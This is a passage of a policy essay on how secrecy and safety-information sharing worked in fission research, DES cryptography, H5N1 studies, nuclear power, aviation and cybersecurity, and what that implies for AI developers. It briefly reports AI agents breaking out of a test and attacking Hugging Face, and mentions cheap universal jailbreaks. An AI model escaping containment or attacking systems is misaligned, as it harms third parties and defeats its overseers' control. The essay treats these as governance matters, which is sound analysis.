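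The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist and new member of the National Academy of Sciences. As head of a subcommittee linked to the Academy, he asked journal editors to send him fission papers before printing them. His committee released the harmless ones and circulated the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. It promised authors that their work would eventually be published with its original date and an acknowledgment of their public spirit. Within weeks the committee controlled all publication of American fission research, without government involvement. Breit's terms were close to those Joliot had refused a year earlier, but by then Germany had defeated France, and the request came from an officer of the Academy instead of an unemployed refugee. When a group at the University of California discovered plutonium that December, it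 still sent letters to *Physical Review*, but the details stayed out of print until after the war, according to a book review in Inference (2021).

The most consequential secret may have been a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor of the kind Fermi wanted needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down while absorbing almost none of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon, in the form of graphite, was suitable. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but a senior Columbia physicist backed Szilard and Fermi complied. Later that year German physicists made their own measurements and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart claims only that publication "might conceivably" have changed the course of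 the war. His caution is justified, because secrecy only removed a chance to correct the Germans' own mistake, and nobody knows whether a German reactor would have led to a bomb.

The same silence misled Britain, an ally. French physicists who escaped to England in 1940 favoured deuterium, and the British followed their lead and considered carbon an unlikely choice. With Fermi's figure, they could have made a better judgement.

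Secrecy can also be conspicuous. *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021) opens with the maxim that whoever keeps a secret must also hide the fact of having one. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American and British journals. He concluded that the work had become a military secret, and that April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb project. Soviet spies had already obtained British reports on fission, so it is hard to say how much his letter mattered. But his inference was correct, and Breit's thoroughness had made it easier than it would have been if the journals had kept publishing dull papers on fission.

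Alex Wellerstein writes in his history of nuclear secrecy, quoted in Science for the People, that the physicists' voluntary self-censorship turned "surprisingly quickly" into government control of scientific publication. Many of the bomb's makers came to oppose that control. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts that after the war they argued there was "no secret to be kept" because Soviet scientists were just as able to discover the facts of nature.

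### Cryptography, 1974 to 1994

The next secret, a powerful way to break ciphers, was kept by a much smaller group at IBM. In the early 1970s a banking customer asked IBM to protect the messages between cash machines and a central computer. IBM's team designed a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). By 1974 the team knew of the code-breaking method, which cryptographers now call differential cryptanalysis. Coppersmith (1994), a member of the team, described the method and explained why IBM had kept it secret in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*.

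DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds and mixes in parts of a secret key each time. An attacker who tries to follow one message through the rounds soon gets lost, because every step depends on unknown key bits. In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker gets the target machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a known way, then follows the difference between them. The cipher combines both messages, a and b, with the same key bits k, so the key cancels out:

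(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

Here ⊕ compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The difference then passes through lookup tables, where some output differences are more likely than others. In one table, for example, a particular input difference produces the same output difference in 8 of the 32 possible pairs. An attacker who encrypts enough pairs will find some that followed a likely path through the whole cipher, and can use those pairs to work out bits of the key.

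IBM chose its tables so that no output difference occurs in more than 8 of the 32 pairs. Each table on the path therefore cuts the attacker's chance to a quarter or less, and the team arranged the connections between rounds so that every path involves many tables. The attack on DES is impractical because it needs about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker.

The government published the whole cipher, but IBM did not publish the reasons for its design. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, the team decided that explaining the design would reveal the attack and make the United States lose an advantage over other countries. Only one company and one agency had to agree to keep the secret. Biham and Shamir write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that the team kept it for 18 years.

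Outsiders noticed the missing explanation, as Flerov had noticed the missing papers, but many drew the wrong conclusion. They suspected that the NSA had planted a trap door, a hidden weakness that would let it read the messages. The agency had cut the length of the key by more than half, and according to Schneier's *The Legacy of DES*, nobody outside it had the expertise to analyse the cipher. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence conducted a classified study of the suspicions. Coppersmith denied that there was a hidden weakness. He was defending his own work, but anyone can check his main claim, because the tables are public and do resist the attack.

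DES protected the banks that used it against an attack method they had never heard of. A developer can therefore sometimes give people the benefit of a finding without revealing it. Designers of other ciphers didn't have this protection. The Japanese company Nippon Telegraph and Telephone proposed a cipher called FEAL. Outside researchers broke one version in 1988 with some of the same ideas, and another in 1990 with the full method. FEAL's designers would presumably have done better if they had known what IBM knew.

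Eli Biham and Adi Shamir had been working on the method independently since 1988 and published it soon afterwards. The publication of DES had helped end IBM's secret by giving academics a real cipher to study. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard* quotes an assessment that DES did more than anything else to spur the study of code-breaking. Researchers had also worked out several of IBM's design rules from the published tables.

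The NSA had more difficulty with academics, who built their careers by publishing. In 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who gave only his home address, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that papers on cryptography at a coming symposium might violate arms export law. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the NSA's director denied trying to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, with professors presenting some of their students' papers to ensure their universities' legal backing, and the government took no action. The following year the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, not to disclose an encryption device he had invented, threatening him with a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It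 withdrew the order within months after protests.

The government had reason for concern. Open research could alert foreign governments to flaws in codes that the NSA was reading, and it could shorten the life of American equipment, some of which dated from soon after the Second World War. But businesses needed strong encryption to prevent fraud and sabotage, and Wallerstein notes that too much secrecy could therefore harm national security too.

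In 1980 a nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group, which included mathematicians, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel, looked for a compromise. It rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. It recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. An author who disagreed with the NSA's advice could ask a five-member committee to review it, and could ignore the advice in any case. Davida, a member, dissented because he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

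By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the voluntary system. It had objected to two, and both authors reached an agreement with it. Those numbers suggest a light burden on researchers, but they are little evidence of how much danger the system prevented, since authors decided what to send. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, judged that voluntary review had failed and argued for a new law. Pierce also notes that an internal Justice Department memorandum had found that using the arms export rules to restrain publication of cryptography in advance was unconstitutional, which weakened any threat behind the voluntary system.

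### H5N1 influenza, 2011 to 2012

In 2011, a problem arose that neither Breit nor the NSA had faced, which was how to get a withheld finding to health officials and laboratories all over the world. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for humans in flu research. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review their papers before *Science* and *Nature* printed them.

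The board advised the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone recreate the viruses. It had never made such a recommendation before, and nobody had to follow it. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that the board wanted people to know H5N1 could cause a pandemic, which had been uncertain. Because the board did not try to hide the result, there was no revealing silence like the one Flerov noticed. However, the public dispute created what Bostrom calls an attention hazard by showing which experiment was worth repeating.

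The journals agreed to consider the cuts if flu researchers and health authorities could still get the full details. The government tried to build a secure channel for sharing them but failed. Experts whom the World Health Organization convened in February 2012 concluded that nobody could devise one quickly, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012). American and Dutch export rules were one obstacle, and they made it easier to publish the details in full than to send them only to selected recipients. CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study* explains that withholding information for security reasons triggers export control law, which would have made it impossible to share the missing data.

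There was still no channel when the board met again at the end of March. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some revision. The majority thought that the papers would not enable anyone to cause harm in the near term, partly because the mutations did not appear to make a virus both highly lethal and airborne. They also thought that the data could help officials watch for dangerous strains, and that redaction might damage international cooperation on flu. The six dissenters believed that Fouchier's virus was airborne and about as dangerous as the natural strain. They pointed out that existing surveillance could not detect such a virus in time, so the benefits of publication would come slowly.

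The board said it reversed its decision because of new facts about the viruses and their value to public health. One member told CTV News that the board would have preferred to keep the redactions but had concluded that this wasn't feasible. Another, Michael Osterholm, complained in a leaked letter that officials had arranged a one-sided meeting to get the result they wanted. The new facts and the lack of a channel for sharing the redacted details probably both mattered, and the votes don't show which mattered more.

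According to Osterholm's letter, Fouchier had told the board about a further mutation that made an airborne strain easier to produce. The board asked him not to add anything that would help someone build a virus both highly lethal and airborne, and the mutation stayed out of the papers. Osterholm thought this only put off the argument until the next paper.

The review also came very late. The biologist Richard Ebright, quoted in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, welcomed new US rules requiring officials to assess such projects before funding them, because concerns about the H5N1 work had surfaced only on the eve of publication. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) later proposed four signs that a flu finding might need restriction: it creates a strain that could do substantial harm,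 the harm could come soon, countermeasures are inadequate, and misuse would take little extra information or skill. The report left open whether a finding had to show all four. It also suggested that a delay until a vaccine or other defence became available might be enough in some cases.

### What Wasil and colleagues took from other fields

In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues reviewed practices in biology, computer security and nuclear technology and adapted some of them for AI developers. They proposed that each developer set up a review board drawn from its technical safety, governance and security teams. Like the NSABB, the board could recommend publishing a paper in full, in part or not at all. They urged researchers to consult the board before starting a project, which would avoid a late crisis like the one over H5N1. Unlike the NSABB's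 members, however, the board's members would work for the organization they were judging, and Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that an employee who knows the company's leaders want to publish might fear retaliation for objecting.

They also suggested that researchers fill out a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before a major release, modeled on safety checklists in aviation and surgery. These checklists have reduced deaths in hospitals, but surgeons generally know which steps prevent an error. Researchers who have already decided to publish could easily write answers that justify the decision.

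A more unusual proposal was "responsive release". Researchers would write up a sensitive finding, time-stamp it and store it in an encrypted private repository. They would publish it when another team published something similar, or after a set period if they chose. The time stamp would prove who was first. Robert Hooke used an anagram for the same purpose when he announced his law of springs in the 17th century. Szilard and Breit had offered physicists a similar promise. Wasil and colleagues concede that the discoverers would still have to share the credit, that someone would have to judge what counts as similar, and that useful safety research might come out more slowly.

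The history of DES suggests a further problem with this rule. IBM would have published around 1990, once the academics had, and the suspicions about a trap door might have ended a few years earlier. But FEAL's designers would still have received no warning. And if several developers each deposited the same finding in a private repository, none would publish it, so nothing would trigger its release.

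Wasil and colleagues found a more encouraging example in a study of a newly discovered and highly lethal nerve toxin. The scientists left its genetic sequence out of their paper but gave it to colleagues who were developing an antitoxin. The H5N1 researchers had no such private channel, although theirs would have had to reach far more people. Wasil and colleagues also took from nuclear diplomacy the idea that others may accept restrictions more readily if they get something useful in return. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that renounced nuclear weapons got access to peaceful nuclear technology, and leading AI developers could similarly share whatever is clearly safe.

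### How well the cases fit AI

Wallerstein warned in 1982 against assuming that reviewing papers would work in other fields as it had in cryptography. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who mostly knew one another and published fewer than 100 papers a year. Dangerous papers were rare, and the agency that reviewed papers understood the work because it used cryptography itself. AI lacks these advantages, though some government agencies may be technically capable.

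| Case | Who had to agree | Ease of repeating the work | Role of the state | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | Laboratories in several countries in 1939; mainly American journals and physicists in 1940 | Possible in a few well-equipped laboratories | None at first, then full control | For priority and research funds |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the NSA | Possible with few resources but rare expertise | Advice to stay silent | Between makers of ciphers |
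| H5N1 | Two teams, two journals and the governments that controlled exports | Possible with well-known techniques in specialist laboratories | Non-binding advice, plus export law | For scientific credit |
| Frontier AI | Many companies in several countries, plus outside researchers | Ranges from a cheap prompt to a very expensive training run | Export controls in one case in 2026 | For customers, staff and investment |

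In the number of parties involved, AI most resembles fission research in the spring of 1939. The Frontier Model Forum's members could agree to keep a jailbreak quiet, but the agreement would not bind xAI, Chinese developers or independent researchers. Any of them could publish the jailbreak, either for reasons as understandable as Joliot's or by accident, as the Berkeley physicists did.

How long secrecy lasts depends heavily on how hard the finding is to repeat, which varies enormously in AI. Some universal jailbreaks cost very little to find, as FAR.AI's tests showed, so hiding one would gain a developer little time. A method that takes a huge training run to test is more like Fermi's carbon measurement, because a rival must spend a lot to check it and may get the wrong answer. History probably makes secrecy look less durable than it is, since historians can describe only the secrets that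 somebody eventually revealed.

The need for physical materials also gave the older secrets some protection. A physicist who had read every paper on fission in 1939 still needed uranium, a great deal of equipment and years of work to make a bomb, whereas someone with a working jailbreak can use it immediately. Wasil and colleagues similarly note that people can download the files for a 3D-printed gun many times before anyone takes them down.

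Governments can enforce secrecy more firmly than scientists can, but the H5N1 case shows that government rules may also keep information from the people who need it. In AI, an export order like the one on Fable 5 could similarly prevent a developer from warning a foreign rival about a shared flaw if the order covered technical details.

The comparison is weakest on commercial rivalry. Physicists, academic cryptographers and virologists built their careers by publishing, so somebody had to persuade them to hold back. AI companies often profit from keeping their methods secret and may need persuading to pass on a warning. IBM is the closest parallel because it kept quiet about an attack that its own cipher resisted and a competitor's did not. Coppersmith attributes the silence to national security, and nothing in his account suggests a commercial motive. But secrecy did IBM little harm beyond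 some suspicion about DES, so the company had no strong business reason to challenge the NSA's view.

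## How have competing firms in other industries shared safety knowledge?

Airlines and nuclear power companies built systems for sharing safety knowledge after accidents that an earlier warning might have prevented. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance from air traffic control and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to TWA.

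The nuclear industry missed a similar chance to share a safety warning. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation cut the flow of cooling water. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to alert its other customers. It had not done so by March 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake and part of the reactor's core melted.

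### Nuclear power

The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979. INPO describes its methods in a chapter of *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). All 22 companies with a licence to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States belong to INPO. Their dues cover most of its budget of about $110 million, and their chief executives sit on its board.

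When something goes wrong at a plant, its staff enter a report in a database that all members can read. The most urgent reports are due within six business days and complete accounts within 90 days. INPO's analysts screen the reports and send any wider lessons to every member in bulletins with four levels. Members must act on the recommendations in the two highest levels, and INPO checks at its next visit that they have. By contrast, the steel engineers whom von Hippel interviewed could ignore a rival's advice.

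INPO also rates each plant. About every two years it sends either a full review team, typically 18 to 25 people, or a smaller group. The reviewers, who include staff on loan from other companies, watch the plant's crews at work and in simulated emergencies. INPO scores the plant from 1 to 5 and gives the result to the company's chief executive. It also sends its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's collective insurer, and a plant's results affect what its owner pays for insurance.

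INPO shares general lessons with its members, but not the detailed results for each plant, information about individual employees, or data on power markets. Members promise not to pass its reports to outsiders or use them for competitive advantage, and to avoid using them in lawsuits. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC refuse a public-interest group's request for INPO reports, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release them. But if INPO finds a breach of federal rules and the company fails to report it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out.

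The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its plant ratings confidential. It argues that plant staff would stop speaking frankly if outsiders could misuse what they said. This is plausible, but people who live near a badly rated plant cannot learn its rating.

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), based on more than a hundred interviews, is the best-known account of why the companies accepted all this. As the title suggests, an accident at one company's plant could bring public anger and new regulation on all the others. Rees described INPO as a powerful force for change in an industry whose earlier safety practices had been appalling. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, he also identified learning from experience as a main theme in the recommendations of the presidential commission on Three Mile Island.

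If a company ignores INPO, INPO can go to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend its membership. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, this pressure worked slowly, and only after the regulator, the NRC, had acted. INPO had criticised the plant for years before the NRC shut it down in March 1987, after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing letter about its management, and the company's two top executives soon left.

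By the end of 2024, according to the NRC's report, the median plant was available to produce over 93% of its maximum output, and radiation doses and industrial accidents were near record lows. INPO wrote this part of the report, and nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison. INPO also tends to intervene when a trend has turned bad, and some of those trends would have reversed anyway.

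The history of one programme gives slightly better evidence. Main generator failures that cut or delayed power production doubled between 1999 and 2003. INPO began special review visits in 2004 and suspended them once performance improved. In 2016 it resumed monitoring because problems with the generators' supporting systems had increased. This pattern is consistent with the visits having helped, though a dozen more years of wear on the equipment could also explain the later increase.

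### Aviation

After the Dulles crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their mistakes and promised not to punish most of those who did. Few pilots trusted the FAA, which could take away their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which knew aviation but had no power over pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

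Anyone involved in a flight can send NASA a report, including pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. The form has a detachable strip with the sender's name and contact details. Analysts first look for accidents and crimes, which they pass to the authorities with the name attached. For any other report, they may call the sender with questions, and NASA then sends the strip back as proof of filing and keeps no copy of the name. Analysts remove other identifying details, such as the airline, and add many of the reports to a searchable public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

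An FAA rule forbids the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of the mistake in another way, it can still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence as long as the person reported the mistake within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, and has had no other violation in the past five years. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude therefore has a selfish reason to report it to NASA promptly.

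NASA received about 400 aviation safety reports a month in the early years and now receives roughly 100,000 a year, for a total of about two million. These figures are a poor measure of how safe flying is, because people choose what to report. An increase may reflect more danger or more trust in NASA.

Airlines later began to pool the speed, height and other measurements that airliners record throughout a flight, which do not depend on anyone choosing to report. Since 2007, airlines have contributed this data to an FAA programme run by the non-profit MITRE. MITRE combines it with crews' reports and shows each airline how it compares with the rest, without naming the others. An airline whose pilots often approach a certain runway too fast can then tell whether its training is at fault or every airline has the same trouble there. The FAA has agreed not to use the data to punish anyone.

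The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint government and industry group, calculated that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The data pool can explain very little of that fall, because it opened only in 2007. The team also shared analyses of past accidents, but engines, cockpit warning systems and training were improving at the same time, so the effect of sharing is hard to isolate. The same is true of NASA's system. Soon after the Dulles crash, the FAA ordered airlines to install equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, which would have reduced such crashes even if nobody had sent NASA a report.

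Sharing can also succeed and still not prevent an accident if nobody acts on the information. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board later found 15,214 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and a commercial aeroplane had come close to each other near that airport. On 85 of those occasions, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA already had the data before the collision, and voluntary reports had also described such encounters, but nobody had moved the helicopter route.

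### Cybersecurity

In 1998 a presidential directive encouraged companies in important industries to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), through which they could warn one another of cyberattacks. Banks started theirs the next year, and water, health care and other sectors now have them too.

A company that spots an attack sends the threat indicators to its ISAC, and can usually ask the staff to hide its name. The report is marked with a colour that shows how widely recipients may share it. Red limits it to named people, amber to the recipient's organisation and sometimes its clients, and green to the wider community. Members promise to respect these limits, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives them legal protection. When that law lapsed in September 2025, some companies said they would keep sharing and others would not commit, according to FDD (2026),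 a Washington research institute. Legal protection therefore probably affects how much at least some companies share.

Companies join mainly because they want the warnings, which leads to the free-riding that Gal-Or and Ghose described. Unlike INPO, an ISAC doesn't inspect its members, so it cannot tell whether a company that reports no attacks is hiding one or hasn't noticed any. ISACs publish little about how many members contribute.

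The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs Automated Indicator Sharing, a service that passes cyber threat indicators between computers automatically. In 2018 about 190 organisations outside the federal government received its data, but only six contributed any. In 2020 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, found that many of the indicators lacked the context needed to act on them. The inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency had stopped supplying them.

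The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) blames such results on government management, which it argues fails to deliver timely and useful information. The ISACs may do better, because their members work in the same industry and often know one another. IT-ISAC, the ISAC for the information technology industry, acknowledges in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* (2025) that people once considered ISACs ineffective, but says they have since proved their worth. It gives no figures, and it was arguing against creating a competitor.

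### Four conditions for sharing

Four conditions help explain why nuclear companies and airlines share more reliably than ISAC members seem to. An accident at one company hurts the others, a neutral organisation receives the reports, people who report are protected, and a regulator can step in if voluntary measures fail.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Aviation | Cybersecurity | Frontier AI in the United States |
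|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Strong | Fairly strong | Weak in most sectors | Partial |
| Neutral host | INPO, which the industry controls | NASA and MITRE | ISACs, which their members control | The Frontier Model Forum, for its members |
| Protection for reporters | Confidentiality, but not for breaches of rules | Limited immunity for individuals | Confidentiality and a temporary law | Confidentiality among the Forum's members |
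| Regulator in the background | The NRC, which can close a plant | The FAA, which can ground an airline | Differs by sector | No dedicated federal regulator, but some emergency powers |

Shared fate was unusually strong in nuclear power because the companies hardly competed. In 1979 most American electricity companies had a monopoly in their own area, so they could not win customers from a company that had an accident. In terms of the earlier worked decision, L was large and A was close to zero. INPO says that its members have kept sharing even though some now compete with each other. This is encouraging, but the sharing began years before the competition did. Airlines are a closer match for AI developers because they compete for the same passengers, but they rarely advertise that they are safer than their rivals, as some AI developers do.

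The public reaction to one company's accident could hurt all AI developers, but so far this has not led them to disclose incidents promptly. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI and other developers revealed further breakouts. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), they often disclosed these weeks or months after the events, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found out. INPO's members would have had to tell one another about the most urgent of these events within six business days.

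A host can treat companies equally and still not be neutral between the industry and the public. INPO treats its members alike, but they pay for it and govern it. The Frontier Model Forum resembles INPO in this respect, but it has no comparable system of inspections and ratings, so it has to rely on what its members choose to send. NASA was independent of both the airlines and the regulator, and AI developers have no equivalent host.

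Protection is weakest for individuals. An engineer at an AI company who makes a dangerous mistake in setting up a test can't get immunity by reporting it to a neutral body. The task force that CNA described, a group of advisers to President Trump, has discussed how to let operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and emergency services, disclose cyberattacks without fear of legal consequences, but that discussion was not about AI developers.

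The US government can act against a developer, as it did when it imposed export controls on Fable 5. But AI has no equivalent of the NRC or the FAA, with inspectors and published rules, so a developer cannot easily predict what will prompt the government to act. The Center for a New American Security (2025) judged that voluntary arrangements between AI developers and the federal government already faced hurdles and would probably be insufficient as the disadvantages of openness grew. The Peach Bottom case supports that view, since even INPO, which had much stronger powers over its members, needed the regulator's help.

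AI failures can also be harder to investigate than most failures in aviation or nuclear power. An AI system may respond differently when someone repeats the same request, so investigators may be unable to reproduce what went wrong. By contrast, a reactor valve that sticks in Ohio can stick the same way in Pennsylvania, and engineers can test it. More than 400 people discussed this and other problems at a federal workshop in May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Participants recommended common formats for recording and reporting incidents, which nuclear companies and airlines have had for decades.

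### The proposed AI-ISAC

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to share information about AI security threats among critical industries. The plan assigned the job to the Department of Homeland Security, working with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber office. Cybersecurity Dive noted that this would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry.

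Progress on the AI information-sharing centre has been slow. On February 3, 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that there was no timeline for it. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) quotes him calling the plan a "pre-decisional memo". Officials were still weighing several options and wanted to avoid duplicating the work of private groups. By mid-November 2026, no one had publicly announced that the centre had opened.

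IT-ISAC argues that the new centre is unnecessary because AI is one of many tools that attackers use, existing ISACs already discuss it, and the government could share its intelligence with them today. This argument is persuasive for a bank that wants to know how criminals are using AI, but less so for a developer that wants to know which jailbreaks work on its model or why a rival's agents escaped from a test, because few members of the existing ISACs build such models. The Action Plan's wording, however, suggests that the centre is meant mostly for organisations like the bank.

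In June 2026 President Trump ordered the government to create a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models discover, and the White House announced it in July as Gold Eagle. Gold (2026) reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that government and industry engineers would check the flaws, decide which were most urgent and help fix them. Developers take part voluntarily, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Gold Eagle handles flaws that AI finds in other people's software, so it does not replace an exchange about flaws in the AI models themselves.

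It is also unclear who would run an AI-ISAC. In August 2026 the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the government classify AI as critical infrastructure and put CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reports that this would give AI companies access to federal threat intelligence and help after attacks, often for free. A former homeland security official told Johnson to expect a turf war between agencies. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, pointed out that as of November CISA had been absent from public discussion of the president's AI task force. The task force discussed progress on national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information at its November 12 meeting.

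## What do AI developers withhold from one another?

AI developers once published much of their research where competitors could read it. OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that it would encourage its researchers to publish code and would share any patents with the world, as *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in a public paper. Google was slow to make money from it, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, and OpenAI used the design to build ChatGPT.

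OpenAI made an exception in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading articles, so it released a smaller, weaker version first and the full one only that November. It still published a paper on how the model worked.

In March 2023 OpenAI went much further, leaving the model's size, architecture, training data, hardware and training method out of its technical report on GPT-4. It cited competition and safety as reasons but did not say how much each counted. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever gave a safety argument to The Verge. He expected AI to become so powerful that giving it away would be unwise, and he called the company's earlier openness wrong, according to FOX Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*.

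Google changed its policy at about the same time, partly out of concern that its papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT. FOX Business, citing the Washington Post, reports that Google began letting researchers publish a finding only after the company had a chance to use it in products. This rule is hard to explain except as a commercial one, because using a finding in a product doesn't show whether it is dangerous. By April 2025 Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had added stricter vetting. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that seven current and former scientists told the Financial Times about the change and said it was meant to protect the company's competitive edge.

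Some companies became more open about model weights during the same years. Meta tried to stop the spread of its leaked LLaMA weights in 2023, then released the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to download that July. Google and OpenAI later released some open-weight models too. But a company can publish a model's weights without revealing its training data and methods, which a rival would need to build the next model.

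### What developers publish now

When a developer releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card or model card, a document describing the tests it ran and the risks it found. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies tend to disclose their models' capabilities and risks but give limited detail about how they tested them. They were most secretive about training data, the computing power used in training, and how people use the models after release. A competitor can therefore read that a model passed a test of whether it helps users with biological weapons without learning enough to run the same test on its own model.

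The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, perhaps partly because the index added questions and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Individual lapses are easier to interpret. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report, and Google was late with its model card for Gemini 2.5. British lawmakers called Google DeepMind's delay a breach of trust (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, 2025).

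Much of this publication is voluntary, and developers and their critics disagree about how much the law should require. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticises a leaked draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. He says the bill would bar US states from requiring developers to publish their safety plans and tests or to report incidents.

### How companies keep findings inside

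Researchers usually have to pass an internal review before they can publish. The Financial Times reports that authors at DeepMind must convince several staff members, and that "strategic" papers on generative AI face a six-month embargo. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind bars some papers outright.

Some former employees say OpenAI's publication review has also become stricter. The forum essay *On closed-door AI safety research* reports that, according to one former policy researcher, approval took more steps than before and it was especially hard to publish a problem without a solution. Miles Brundage, who led policy research there until October 2024, gave a more benign explanation. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI accused of self-censoring research that paints AI in a bad light*, he said OpenAI had become so high-profile, and so many people examined its work from different angles,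 that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about.

A review with many approvers can suppress research even if no one intends to hide it. Suppose five reviewers each approve 90% of papers, and any one of them can block a paper. If they decide independently, only about 59% of papers pass. Reviewers who get blamed for embarrassing papers, but not for unpublished ones, will approve even fewer.

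Companies can also compartmentalize information so that only people who need it for their work can see it. This limits how much one careless or dishonest employee can give away, but it can also keep a safety researcher from learning that a colleague on another project has already seen the same failure. Some information usually gets out anyway. A former OpenAI employee quoted in the essay said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", which may help companies whose staff live near one another.

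Employment contracts restrict what staff can say. OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling confidential information, according to an Axios report relayed by 72news.ru's *Специалисты по искусственному интеллекту подняли бунт в ведущих ИИ-компаниях* (2026). The same report attributes researchers' continuing power over their employers to a shortage of skilled people.

Some contracts at DeepMind in Britain forbid staff to disparage the company, in some cases for life. Главком's *Працівники Google заявили про заборону говорити про ризики ШІ* reports that The Washington Post saw one such contract and spoke to two employees who said the wording discouraged them from discussing possible harms of AI in public. A confidentiality clause can protect dangerous details, but information hazards cannot justify a ban on disparagement, because it also covers opinions about facts that everyone already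 knows.

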